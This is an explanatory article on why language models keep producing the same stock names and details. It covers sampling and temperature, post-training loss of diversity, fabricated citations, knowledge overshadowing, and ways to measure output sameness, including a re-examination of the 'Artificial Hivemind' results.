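# Stock names and details in AI-written text: causes, use in detection, harms and remedies

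## How a language model fills in a detail nobody specified

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Users rarely specify every detail. If someone asks for a story about a software developer without giving a name, age or town, the model supplies them. A default detail is a name, place, number or other specific that a model supplies far more often than its alternatives when the prompt (the text the user sends) leaves the choice open. Unrelated users get the same default details. For example, *Why Do Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Someone Named ‘Elias Thorne’?* (Dellinger, 2026) describes the lighthouse keeper Elias as a recurring character in chatbot fiction.

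In the 2026 blog post *AI Names*, Jochen Voss recalls asking Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, to name various characters and repeatedly getting Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen. Claude also kept suggesting the surname Voss, so Jochen Voss at first suspected that it had somehow seen the user's own name. A web search turned up other people who were getting "Voss" just as often.

So Voss tested one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the prompt "I need a name for xxx in a novel" and an instruction to output only the name. Voss replaced xxx with nine different roles and ran each version 100 times. The third column below adds up the full lists by first name.

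| Role | Most frequent answer | Most frequent first name | Different answers in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a software developer | Marcus Chen (100) | Marcus (100) | 1 |
| the protagonist's wife | Eleanor (80) | Eleanor (80) | 6 |
| a woman living in York, UK | Eleanor Hartley (50) | Eleanor (100) | 15 |
| a man living in York, UK | Thomas Hargreaves (35) | Thomas (99) | 22 |
| the protagonist's husband | Marcus (34) | Marcus (34) | 30 |
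| a spaceship pilot | Kira Voss (31) | Kira (66) | 32 |
| a travelling wizard | Aldric Wayfarer (18) | Aldric (52) | 49 |
| a plumber | Mario Castellano (17) | Frank (47) | 46 |
| the protagonist | Mara Chen (11) | Elena (40) | 55 |

All the men in York were named Thomas except one, who was named William. Of the 100 pilots, 91 have first names beginning with K, 89 have surnames beginning with V, and 40 have the surname Voss. Sorting the plumbers' names makes the repetition among them easier to see. Seventy are named Frank or Mario, and most of their surnames are Polish, Italian or Irish (Kowalski, Castellano, Donnelly), though one is named Frank Dripley.

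This result comes from one model and one wording of the prompt. Anthropic launched the model on 29 September 2025 (Nolan, 2025, *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it says can build software*). According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retired it from its own programming interface (API) on 30 November 2026, so nobody can now repeat the test there. Other Claude models have produced much the same results. For *Marcus, Marcus, Marcus!*, Smith collected about 37,500 supposedly random names from five of them in early 2026. When asked plainly for a randomly selected male name, Claude Opus 4.5 returned Marcus 100 times out of 100.

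### Scores, probabilities and a random draw

A model builds a name from tokens, the small units of text it reads and writes. A token can be a whole word, part of a word or a single character. For Claude, a token averages about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. A short first name may therefore be one token, while a long surname may be several.

Given the prompt, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software around the model then draws one token at random, weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this process until it draws the token that marks the end of the answer.

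Each draw changes the odds for the next one. In Voss's lists, 17 of the 23 Marios had the surname Castellano, but only 6 of the 47 Franks did. Suppose every first name and every surname is a single token. A program that took the most likely token at each step would start with Frank, then add Kowalski, the most likely surname after Frank. It would return Frank Kowalski every time, although Mario Castellano is the more likely full name (17 in 100 against 11).

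How evenly the draw spreads over the options depends partly on a setting called temperature. As the programming site Real Python explains, the software divides each score by the temperature before it applies softmax. With scores z and temperature T, the probability of token i is

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

An equivalent method is to take the probabilities at temperature 1, raise each to the power 1/T, and rescale them so they add up to one. If Voss's counts for the plumbers are taken as the probabilities at temperature 1, Frank has 47% and Mario 23%. At temperature 0.5, Frank would rise to about 78% and Mario would fall to 19%. At temperature 2, they would have 23% and 16%, and names such as Eddie and Dutch would gain. Frank would still be the most likely name, because dividing every score by the same number never changes the words' ranking. The database company Neo4j stresses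 this point in its course *GenAI and GraphRAG*.

The model probably repeats Marcus Chen because it gives the name nearly all of the probability, rather than because the temperature was low. Voss does not report the temperature, which Anthropic still let callers adjust on Sonnet 4.5, and a setting near zero would select the most likely token almost every time. But the same test produced 55 different protagonists, which rules out a setting close to zero. Smith got the 100 Marcuses from Opus 4.5 at Anthropic's default of 1.0, which was also the maximum. Even a name with a 97% chance would come up 100 times in a row in only about one experiment in twenty, so the true figure for Marcus Chen is likely higher.

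A higher temperature would have helped somewhat, if the interface had allowed one. If the full name is treated as a single choice with a probability of 97%, and one rival name holds the remaining 3%, Marcus Chen would still come up 85% of the time at temperature 2. If thirty rivals shared the 3% equally, the figure would be 51%. But a higher temperature also raises the probability of the thousands of tokens that make no sense in that position, which makes the text less coherent.

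Users are losing control of temperature in any case. Anthropic removed the setting from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026 and tells developers to steer the model through the prompt instead. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0. Some newer models also write hidden reasoning before the answer, and Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* explains that developers cannot switch this off on that model. Any name in the answer then depends on a longer chain of earlier draws, though each draw works the same way.

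### Why the same name reaches different users

A human author who has named three developers Marcus Chen will probably notice, but a model can't detect the repetition unless the earlier names are in the text it is processing. Anthropic's API reference page, *Create a Message*, describes conversations as "stateless", meaning that the calling program has to send the earlier turns again with each new message. Since November 2026 the company has also offered to store a conversation on its servers, but according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* the stored conversation expires five minutes after its last request. This saves the caller from resending that conversation, but it doesn't carry anything over to anyone else's.

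Two strangers who send the same prompt to the same model therefore start from the same probabilities. The service runs the whole calculation again for each request and, as Smith points out, does not return a stored answer. Each time, nearly all the probability falls on one name. If a thousand novelists had each asked Sonnet 4.5 for a software developer using Voss's wording, nearly all would have received Marcus Chen, and none would have had reason to think the name unusual.

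In *B-score*, Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for a random digit from 0 to 9. They asked 30 times in separate conversations, then 30 times in a row within one conversation, where the model's earlier answers stayed in the text. The answer was 7 about 70% of the time in the separate conversations, but each digit came up about 10% of the time within the single conversation. The model and the question were the same, so the difference came from the visible record of past answers. For random choices among four options, the share of the most frequent answer fell from 77% in separate conversations to 29% in a single one. For questions that asked for a preference, it fell only from 89% to 68%.

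Anyone who asks for thirty names in one chat may therefore think the model is fairly inventive. The repetition appears only when somebody compares separate conversations.

Telling the model to vary its answers does not work as well as showing it the answers it has already given. Smith also tried a longer prompt that asked for a female name from any culture and any period, and told the model to imagine all such names as equally likely. Sonnet 4.5 returned Amara 105 times out of 105. The new instruction changed the probabilities, but every request used the same prompt and included none of the earlier answers.

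### Where the probabilities come from

The scores depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers train a model in stages and seldom publish what went into each. Olmo 3, an open family of models, is an exception, and its developers released a copy after every stage. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) used the seven-billion-parameter versions to track how varied the answers were after each stage.

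The first stage of training produces the base model, which is trained only to predict the next token in a very large body of text, about 6 trillion tokens in the main phase for Olmo 3. A base model continues whatever document it is given. It may follow a request for a name with a name or with three more similar requests, because both patterns occur in its training text. All training after this stage is called post-training.

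The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. It trains on prompts paired with good responses until it reliably responds like an assistant. Olmo 3 Instruct, the general-purpose version of Olmo 3, trained on about 2.2 million examples, some of which came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. A new model may therefore be imitating another model's writing at this stage.

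In preference tuning, people or a model standing in for them judge which of two or more answers to the same prompt is better, and training makes answers like the preferred one more probable. Olmo 3 Instruct was trained on about 260,000 pairs of such answers. Anthropic says it trained Claude with one form of preference tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank example texts and the model learns to produce text resembling the higher-ranked ones.

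In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, receives a score for each, and shifts towards what scored well. The human-feedback method just described is one use of it. In the last stage of Olmo 3's training, the scores came from automatic checks, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem was right. These checks have no direct bearing on what a character in a novel is called, but training on their scores adjusts the same weights the model uses to choose a name.

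Voss tested only the finished assistant, so we can't tell from the counts which training stage produced the name Marcus Chen. Karouzos and colleagues measured the overall change in Olmo 3 by generating 16 answers to each prompt and comparing how much they differed in meaning. Averaged over 15 tasks, the finished Instruct model kept 34% of the base model's diversity. A version trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without imitation or preference tuning, kept 93%. Some of the base model's diversity came from answers that were wrong in different ways, so losing that part did no harm. Lost diversity is harder to justify in fiction, where many different stories would be acceptable.

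### Mode and mode collapse

The mode of a distribution is its most probable output. For Voss's software developer the mode is Marcus Chen, and for the wizard it is Aldric Wayfarer, although that name made up only 18 answers in 100. A strong mode can be what the user needs. For example, a model asked for the only even prime number should answer 2 every time.

Mode collapse occurs when a model's outputs concentrate on one or a few options although many would be acceptable. *Forty Shades of Blue*, a 2026 paper on training models for variety, uses "mode" a little more loosely, for the whole "narrow set of responses" that tuned models favour over the wider range of plausible ones. In either sense, "mode collapse" applies only where the choice was open, which somebody has to judge.

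Counting distinct outputs can miss how similar they are. Voss's 100 wizards had 49 different names, but 79 of the wizards had a surname or epithet beginning with "Way" or "Wander". Karouzos and colleagues found something similar on a larger scale. After post-training, Olmo 3's stories used a more varied vocabulary than the base model's, but the effective number of different stories among 16 written to one prompt fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. A model acting as judge still preferred the tuned models' individual stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

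Counts like these raise three questions. The first is whether a stock name helps identify AI-written text. An editor who finds a developer named Marcus Chen in a manuscript may suspect that a machine wrote it, but how strongly the name suggests this depends on how often human authors pick it, which Voss did not measure. The second is whether the pattern harms the groups depicted, since every developer has a Chinese surname and most of the plumbers have Polish, Italian or Irish ones. This is partly a factual question about how the pattern compares with real people and how it affects readers. The third is whether training can do more than replace one stock name with another, such as Marcus with Amara, and whether model developers should want it to when a person who asked for one name got a usable one.

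## What counts as fabricated, and what counts as typical

Voss asked Claude for a character in a novel, and Claude supplied the name Marcus Chen. This was not a mistake, because readers expect a novel's characters to be made up. If a news report attributed an invented quotation about interest rates to a Marcus Chen, the name would be part of a falsehood, because readers could reasonably take him for a real person.

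### Fiction, placeholders and false facts

Users who ask for a story want invented people, and those who ask for a sample invoice want placeholders that show where the real details belong. "Jane Smith, 123 Main Street" works well as a placeholder because readers recognise it as filler. A false detail presented as fact, such as a nonexistent expert or paper, is more dangerous because somebody may rely on it.

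Many requests fall between these kinds. A medical teacher might ask for a practice case about chest pain and receive "Maria Rodriguez, 54". She is a character, since the students will discuss her as if she were a patient, but the teacher may regard her name as filler. Reusing a filler name in the next case hardly matters, but it is a problem if half the characters in a course are called Maria Rodriguez.

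Whether an invented detail is a placeholder or a false fact can depend on how the text is later used. A paper at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, cites "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection" by Alex Brown and James Wilson. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, found no trace of it in the major bibliographic databases. They treat the generic author names as one sign that a language model made it up, and they are probably right. But a model asked for a sample reference list might well write the same entry, and it would be harmless there. The citation became a false claim, at the latest, when the NeurIPS paper was published.

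The same prompt can produce fiction or false fact, depending on how the user plans to use the text. A request for "a magazine article about sleep" doesn't show whether the user wants a writing exercise or copy for a website. If the article quotes an invented sleep researcher, Dr Elena Vasquez of Lisbon, she is a fictional character in the exercise but a fabricated source if the user publishes it.

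### Typical of the world

People often call stock names "typical", a word with at least four meanings here. In the simplest sense, a name is typical if many people have it. Marcus is an ordinary first name in the United States and Chen is one of the most common surnames in the world, so there must be real software developers called Marcus Chen. But no name is common enough to account for its appearing in 100 answers out of 100.

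In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) compared the names models choose with real ones more systematically. They had 20 language models write short stories in four languages, with each story built around the same five pictograms. They then compared the most frequent names in each language with a civil register. The table leaves out one model that seldom names its characters.

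| Language | Five commonest names in the stories | Five commonest names in the register |
|---|---|---|
| English | Elara (18.0%), Tiber (12.3%), Leo (7.5%), Elias (4.8%), Maya (4.5%) | Jacob (0.7%), Michael (0.6%), Ethan (0.6%), Emma (0.6%), Isabella (0.6%) |
| Spanish | Leo (9.2%), Elara (5.3%), Elias (5.0%), Luna (4.4%), Ana (3.1%) | Maria (12.3%), Jose (5.5%), Juan (3.1%), Francisco (2.5%), Antonio (2.1%) |
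| French | Leo (16.6%), Elara (7.1%), Lea (6.6%), Elias (6.4%), Lila (2.6%) | Leo (0.7%), Gabriel (0.7%), Raphael (0.6%), Louis (0.6%), Louise (0.6%) |
| German | Elias (10.0%), Elara (8.4%), Lina (5.7%), Lena (5.3%), Leo (4.8%) | Sophie (1.0%), Marie (1.0%), Charlotte (0.9%), Maria (0.9%), Emilia (0.9%) |

In English, Spanish and German, the two lists share no names. In French, Leo tops both, but it accounts for 16.6% of the generated characters and only 0.7% of births.

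The percentages should be compared with care, because they come from registers of American births in 2008, French births in 2020 and Berlin newborns in 2023, and from cumulative counts for Spain. Stories also include adults, whose names were fashionable decades ago. These differences could move a name several places up or down a list, but they are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as Leo's.

Real names can be highly concentrated too. In the Spanish register, 12.3% of people are named María, a larger share than Leo's among characters in the Spanish stories. Some of the models' stock names are also popular with real parents. Elias, Lina, Lena and Leo are all among Berlin's 100 most popular names. But none of the five English names is in the American top 100, and Elara is not in the top 100 of any of the four registers.

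A name can also appear in a register without being common. Mozo Quesada and colleagues checked whether each character's first name occurred at all in the list for its language. In English, where the list goes back to 1880, 52.2% of the characters had a listed name, but most of those names were rare. Elara is therefore not typical in the sense of being common, and frequency does little to explain why Marcus Chen keeps appearing. It also doesn't explain why all of Voss's women in York were called Eleanor, since no real city has only one name for women.

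### Typical of a category

In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch showed that people regard some members of a category as better examples than others. For *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories* (1975), she had about 200 American students rate how well various items represented a category, from 1 for a very good example to 7 for a very poor one. In the bird category, robins averaged 1.02, chickens 4.02 and penguins 4.53. The robin is close to the prototype, the example people judge most representative.

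A prototype need not be the most common member of its category. People rate robins as more typical birds than chickens, though the world has far more chickens. Rosch and Carolyn Mervis traced such ratings to shared features. The best examples share many features with other members of their category and few with members of neighbouring ones. Robins fly, sing and build nests in trees, while chickens mostly stay on the ground.

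A researcher could easily apply Rosch's method to names by asking people how typical the name "Eleanor Hartley" is for a woman from York. Without such ratings, Voss's lists from Claude Sonnet 4.5 allow a rougher test. If a name belongs to a category, it should disappear from the lists when the category changes.

The surname Hartley appears only among the York characters, where it belongs to 50 of the 100 women and 16 of the 100 men. None of the 700 characters in the other seven roles has it. Several of the rarer York surnames, such as Whitby and Wetherby, are also towns in Yorkshire, so the model seems to have selected names that sound local. The first name Eleanor is less specific to York. All the York women have it, but so do 80 of the 100 wives and 10 of the protagonists. "Eleanor Hartley" thus appears to combine a surname typical of the place with a first name that the model gives to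 women much more widely.

The name Marcus Chen may also reflect both a stereotype of software developers and the model's general tendency to use the surname Chen. All 100 developers have that surname and none of the plumbers, pilots or wizards do, which suggests an association with the profession. But 19 of the protagonists and 20 of the protagonists' husbands are also called Chen, although those prompts mention no profession.

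Elara does not seem typical of any group of people. Mozo Quesada and colleagues found it among the top two generated names in all four languages, so it can't be typical of the speakers of any one of them. Fantasy readers might rate it a good name for a heroine, but these stories did not have to be fantasy.

### Typical in information theory

Information theory, the mathematical study of messages and how to encode them, gives the word a technical meaning. Take a source that produces symbols one after another, each independent of the last. A symbol with probability p carries a surprise of −log2 p bits, so rare symbols are more surprising than common ones. The source's entropy is the average surprise per symbol:

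H = −Σ p(x) log2 p(x).

A sequence of n symbols belongs to the typical set if its own average surprise is close to the entropy, within a small margin ε:

H − ε ≤ −(1/n) log2 p(x1, …, xn) ≤ H + ε.

The most probable sequence can fall outside this set. For example, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits per toss. In 100 tosses, the most probable sequence is 100 heads, which is about 3.5 billion times as likely as any particular sequence with exactly ten tails. But about 17 trillion sequences have exactly ten tails, so together they come up in 13% of attempts, while 100 heads comes up only once in about 38,000.

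The average surprise of 100 heads is 0.15 bits per toss, well below the entropy. If ε is 0.1, the typical set consists of the sequences with between 7 and 13 tails, and about three in four attempts produce one of these. The most likely single sequence is 100 heads, but it does not look like what the coin normally produces.

*Making the Most of your Model* (Yoshida, 2023) searched for the most probable output of several language models and found that for some prompts it was empty.

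For names, this sense of "typical" applies to whole lists. If we treat Voss's counts for York women as the model's probabilities, the most probable list of 100 women is Eleanor Hartley 100 times over. That list has a surprise of 1 bit per name, well below the entropy of about 2.5 bits, so it would be highly atypical. A typical list has about 50 Eleanor Hartleys and some Ashworths and Whitbys, as the real one did. A typical list of protagonists would include about six Elaras. For the developers, Marcus Chen has nearly all the probability, so the most probable list is also the typical one.

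### Typical of a model

In the remaining sense, a name is typical of a model if it is one of that model's default details. Marcus Chen and Eleanor Hartley are clearly typical of Sonnet 4.5. Elara is at most a minor favourite of that model, which gave the name to 6 protagonists in 100. But Qwen 3.6, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, gave it to 74 characters in about 200 stories in the Mozo Quesada experiment. Google's Gemma 3 used Tiber more than any other name in its English stories, which helped put Tiber second in the table above, although no other model favoured it.

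Some default details are therefore also prototypes, and others are common only in model output. Hartley looks like a prototype, as does Mario for a plumber, because of the video game. Elara seems to be common only in model output. Marcus Chen is somewhere in between, and only ratings from people could show how much of the name's appeal comes from the profession.

### Whether false facts lean towards the frequent answer

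Unlike a request to invent a character, a question about who wrote a particular paper has one right answer. But a model that fails to retrieve the answer often gives one anyway, and it might fall back on the most familiar name.

*Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes one way this could happen. In knowledge overshadowing, a prompt sets two conditions and the answer satisfies only the dominant one. When the researchers asked OLMo, a model with public training data, for outstanding female AI scientists, its list included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. The training data contained 431 mentions of the male counterpart and none of the female one.

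A few striking answers cannot establish a cause, so they also trained several models on invented facts, varying the ratio of common-pattern examples to rare-pattern ones. When asked for the dates of invented events, Meta's Llama-2-7B wrongly gave the common answer to the rare question 45.7% of the time at a ratio of 10 to 1, and 70.5% of the time at 100 to 1. The training data included the rare facts, so their absence cannot explain these errors.

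For the follow-up, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, trained models from scratch on artificial sequences of tokens. Each pair of facts shared most of its wording and differed in a short distinguishing part. If P is the number of examples of the common fact divided by the number for the rare one, the error rate R followed

R(P) = α log(P / P_c),

where α and P_c are constants fitted to the results. Going from 10 to 1 to 20 to 1 therefore adds as many errors as going from 50 to 1 to 100 to 1. Errors also rose with the size of the model, and with the length of the shared wording relative to the distinguishing part.

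The same pattern appears in larger models, at least in single examples. When asked who wrote a paper whose title began "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures", DeepSeek-V3 answered Kaplan, an author of a much better-known paper on scaling laws, instead of the correct answer, Yi Tay.

These experiments show that an imbalance in training data can push a model towards the frequent answer, but not how many everyday errors arise this way. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, come closer by comparing models' wrong answers to real questions with the right ones. They asked six models who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. They measured each answer's fame by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it.

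| Wrong answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo | Median fame of the wrong answer | Median fame of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Birthplaces | 186 | 75 |
| Song performers | 39 | 31.5 |
| Film directors | 5 | 21 |

The model's wrong answers for birthplaces lean strongly towards famous places. Some of this would occur with any method of guessing, because the model tended to fail on players from lesser-known towns, and most cities are better known than those. But the median wrong guess was also more famous than the median birthplace the model got right (132). The model also repeated its guesses, giving only 13 different answers per 100 wrong birthplaces, compared with 79 per 100 wrong directors.

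For film directors, the tendency is reversed. GPT-3.5 Turbo got 94% of the films right, so its few errors may involve unusual films. The five open models made many more errors on films, and their wrong directors were more famous than the right ones in 48% to 64% of cases. For songs, the range was 44% to 60%. That isn't far from what one would expect if fame made no difference. Ni and colleagues also count wrong answers that often appear alongside the subject of the question, such as a film's producer given as its director. With these included, the total is a majority of errors in most of their tests, but a person often mentioned with a film may still be obscure.

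Other evidence on the subject's popularity is mixed. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that false answers that draw on real associations with the subject arise mainly when the subject is popular. In *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (2024), 200 errors sorted by hand showed no significant correlation between the type of error and the popularity of the fact. Neither result shows whether the wrong answer itself is usually a frequent one.

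Invented citations are a test case closer to default names, because they include people's names. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026), author names were the least accurate part of a generated citation for every model tested. In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) gave three models the titles and years of 9,108 real papers and asked for the authors. For papers with at most two citations, the error rate was above 98% for all three models. Even so, the models often had some of the information. When GPT-4o chose among four teams of authors for those papers, its accuracy was 79% after a correction for guessing.

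The false names did not cluster around a few stock names like Marcus Chen, even though Sonnet 4.5 was one of the three models. Chinese names made up 17.3% of the false names and 16.2% of the real ones, and the overall ethnic mix was similarly close. But when Zhong and colleagues counted each distinct name only once, English and other Western names were 1.5 to 1.6 times as common as in the real data, and Russian names were about 0.6 to 0.7 times as common. The classification is rough because it relied on surnames alone.

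This is consistent with Voss's result, because Voss repeated one prompt, whereas every question here contained a different title and so gave the model a different starting point. The instructions also required a list of names, with no option to answer "unknown", so the error rates probably overstate how often an ordinary assistant would volunteer false authors.

Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science and found that about half of the 331,809 citations were invalid. They also measured how stable the citations were when the request was repeated. The highest average score for any model was 0.58 for real citations and 0.23 for invented ones. The references that kept coming back were famous real papers. These results count against the idea that a model repeats one false citation for each topic.

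A citation may be new as a whole but made of stock parts. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes real author names attached to fictitious titles, and Xu and colleagues suggest that models combine names and venues strongly associated with a field. A model could then pair a familiar researcher with a different invented title in every run, much as Voss's wizards kept getting new surnames that began with "Way" or "Wander". The stability scores don't show how often this happens, because they don't track authors separately.

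On this evidence, models that get a fact wrong sometimes favour the frequent answer, most clearly when they know little and the candidates include a few very famous ones, as with cities. There is less evidence about invented people. The closest example to a false biography in these studies is a basketball player's birthplace, and none of the studies counts how often the same nonexistent expert appears in text presented as fact.

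## How sameness in model output is measured

Voss's lists clearly show that Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeats itself, but comparing one list with another, or a model with a group of people, requires a number. The simplest is the share of the most frequent answer, which is 100% for the software developer and 31% for the spaceship pilot. This number ignores how often the other answers repeat. For the pilot, Kira Voss came up 31 times, Kira Vance 19 times and Kira Vex 10 times, but the share would still be 31% if the 69 answers other than Kira Voss had all been different names.

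### Counting repeated names

Shannon entropy, the average surprise defined above, takes in the whole list. For the pilots it comes to 3.7 bits. Bits are hard to picture, so researchers often convert them into the effective number of options, the number of equally likely options that would have the same entropy H:

N_eff = 2^H.

If k names are equally likely, the entropy is log2 k and the effective number is k. The pilots have 32 different names but an effective number of about 13, because most of those names rarely appear.

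Collision probability is the chance that two items drawn at random from a set are the same. If there are N names in all, and name i appears c_i times, it equals

Σ c_i(c_i − 1) / (N(N − 1)).

The first draw produces name i with probability c_i/N, and c_i − 1 of the remaining N − 1 items are copies of it. The result runs from 0, when every name is different, to 1, when all are the same. Ecologists use the same formula, Simpson's index, to measure how far a few species dominate a habitat. Voss's pilots include one name that appears 31 times, others that appear 19, 10, 5 and 4 times, four that appear twice, and 23 that appear once. The sum is

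31×30 + 19×18 + 10×9 + 5×4 + 4×3 + 4×(2×1) = 1,402,

and the names that appear once add nothing. Dividing by 100 × 99 = 9,900 gives 0.14. For the protagonist the sum is only 294, which gives 0.03.

| Names counted | Share of top answer | Entropy (bits) | Effective number | Collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developer, full names | 1.00 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Spaceship pilot, full names | 0.31 | 3.7 | 12.9 | 0.14 |
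| Spaceship pilot, first names | 0.66 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 0.46 |
| The protagonist, full names | 0.11 | 5.3 | 38.7 | 0.03 |
| The protagonist, first names | 0.40 | 3.1 | 8.3 | 0.19 |

Counting first names alone more than triples the pilot's collision probability, because Kira Voss and Kira Vance now match. The right count depends on the question, since readers will notice if pilots keep being called Kira, but an editor needs the full name to judge how suspicious "Marcus Chen" is. Mozo Quesada and colleagues count first names, in lower case and without accents. Their models' ordinary stories have an average collision probability of 7.3%.

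The measures can also give conflicting results because they weight rare answers differently. Another kind of effective number, one divided by the collision probability, is 7 rather than 13 for the pilots' full names. Rare names barely affect it but add substantially to the entropy. *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) compared the words that people and models used to complete sentences about travel destinations. The people's vocabulary was the most evenly spread by an entropy measure but only average by Simpson's index, probably because many people mentioned the same few associations.

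Entropy also tends to come out too low for short lists. Thirty-nine of the 100 protagonists have a name that appears only once, so another hundred requests would almost certainly bring new names and raise the entropy. The collision formula is correct on average for a list of any length.

None of these numbers shows by itself that a model is unusually repetitive, since people share names too. The register figures in the previous section give a rough comparison. In English, the five commonest names in the models' stories are enough to make two random characters match 5.7% of the time, while the five commonest in the American register would make two newborns match about 0.02% of the time. In Spanish the corresponding figures are 1.7% for the characters and 2.0% for real people, mostly because of María. (The stories come from 19 models with different favourites, so a single model would usually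 look worse.)

### Comparing whole answers

Counting works for names because two answers are either the same or not. Two metaphors or two product descriptions are almost never identical word for word, so researchers usually compare them with embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, a vector, and its training gives texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The usual score for two vectors a and b is their cosine similarity,

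cos(a, b) = Σ a_i b_i / (√(Σ a_i²) √(Σ b_i²)),

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. To score 50 answers to one prompt, a researcher computes the cosine for all 1,225 pairs and takes the average.

A similarity score reflects meaning, but also topic, vocabulary, length and tone. Two answers to the same question share most of those other features even if their ideas differ. A score of 0.8 might therefore be remarkable or ordinary, and a researcher needs to know what comparable texts would score to tell which. The best-known dispute in this field centres on the choice of that baseline.

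### The "Artificial Hivemind"

Jiang, Chai and colleagues reported in *Artificial Hivemind* (October 2025) that language models repeat themselves and each other. They started from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and extracted about 26,000 requests with many acceptable answers. They then gave 100 of these requests to more than 70 models, 50 times each at temperature 1.0, and reported detailed results for 25 of the models.

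The average similarity among one model's 50 answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. By comparison, the similarity of randomly paired answers from the whole collection always fell between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself".

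For their main illustration, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. They plotted the embeddings of the 1,250 answers in two dimensions. They wrote that the answers formed "just two primary clusters", a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

The paper won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS 2025. Jiang, a doctoral student at the University of Washington's Allen School, and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgements of the models' answers but no answers written by people. The school's news item about the paper (2026) suggested that ten people asked for a metaphor about time might give ten unique responses, which sounds plausible but which the paper doesn't test.

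In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues re-examined the main results. They collected 50 metaphors on each of 12 topics from 15 newer models and obtained the original answers of 43 models from Jiang and colleagues.

A two-dimensional plot of embeddings leaves out most of the information in them. In the new data, the two dimensions accounted for only 25% to 41% of the variation. Schaeffer and colleagues ran three clustering methods on the full embeddings, and all three found more than two clusters on every topic, though the number varied widely between methods. The method that divided the data most finely found 22 to 41 clusters per topic.

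A more direct check, which needs no embeddings, is to record what each answer compares time to. The researchers had Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, do this for the 750 new answers about time. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. Rarer images included a glacier and a candle. The shares add up to more than 100% because some answers offered several metaphors. Of the original answers from 43 models, 90.2% used a river, 4.5% a thief and only 3.3% anything to do with weaving.

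The description of two clusters was wrong, but the models' answers are still concentrated, around one idea instead of two. Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly that they don't dispute this concentration. The long tail of other images is also thinner than it first appears. Much of it comes from five models that tend to offer several metaphors per answer, and 26 of the 37 images never occur in an answer that commits to one. Among the 617 answers that do commit, the river's share is 85.1% and the effective number of images falls from 6.2 to 1.9. An effective number close to 2 could easily be mistaken for two equal clusters, which is a good reason to report the top share as well.

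Time was also a favourable example for showing sameness. Of the 12 topics, it produced the most similar answers within each model and the third most similar when all the models' answers were pooled.

**The threshold of 0.8**

The original baseline compared answers to unrelated prompts, such as a blurb for an invented religion and an explanation of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Such pairs have a median similarity of about 0.11. Answers on the same topic will score higher, whether a person or a machine wrote them.

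As a stricter baseline, Schaeffer and colleagues proposed pairs of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as one that calls time a river and one that calls it a thief. They used two methods to find these pairs among the original answers.

| How answers were sorted into ideas | Median similarity of different-idea pairs | Share above 0.7 | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters of embeddings (50 prompts) | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
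| Labels from a language model (15 prompts) | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |

Two answers can pass the 0.8 threshold even when their content is quite different. But Jiang and colleagues reported that 61.2% of same-prompt pairs passed it, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. That is about two to three times the rate for pairs of answers with different ideas.

This remainder confirms that models repeat ideas, as the river count had already shown, but not that they do so more than human writers would. The stricter baseline leaves out every pair that shares an idea, so any group that sometimes repeats an idea would exceed it, including a group of people. The remainder may also be too small, because the baseline consists of text written by models. If models share a style when they write about a given subject, that style raises the baseline and reduces the remainder.

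**Telling models apart.** Jiang and colleagues also took the 50 most similar answers to each prompt and counted how many of the 25 models had written them. The average was about 8. The count would be 1 if each model wrote in an entirely distinct way, and Schaeffer and colleagues estimated that it would be about 22 if the models were completely interchangeable. The average is closer to 1 than to 22, but nobody knows what 25 human writers with 50 answers each would score.

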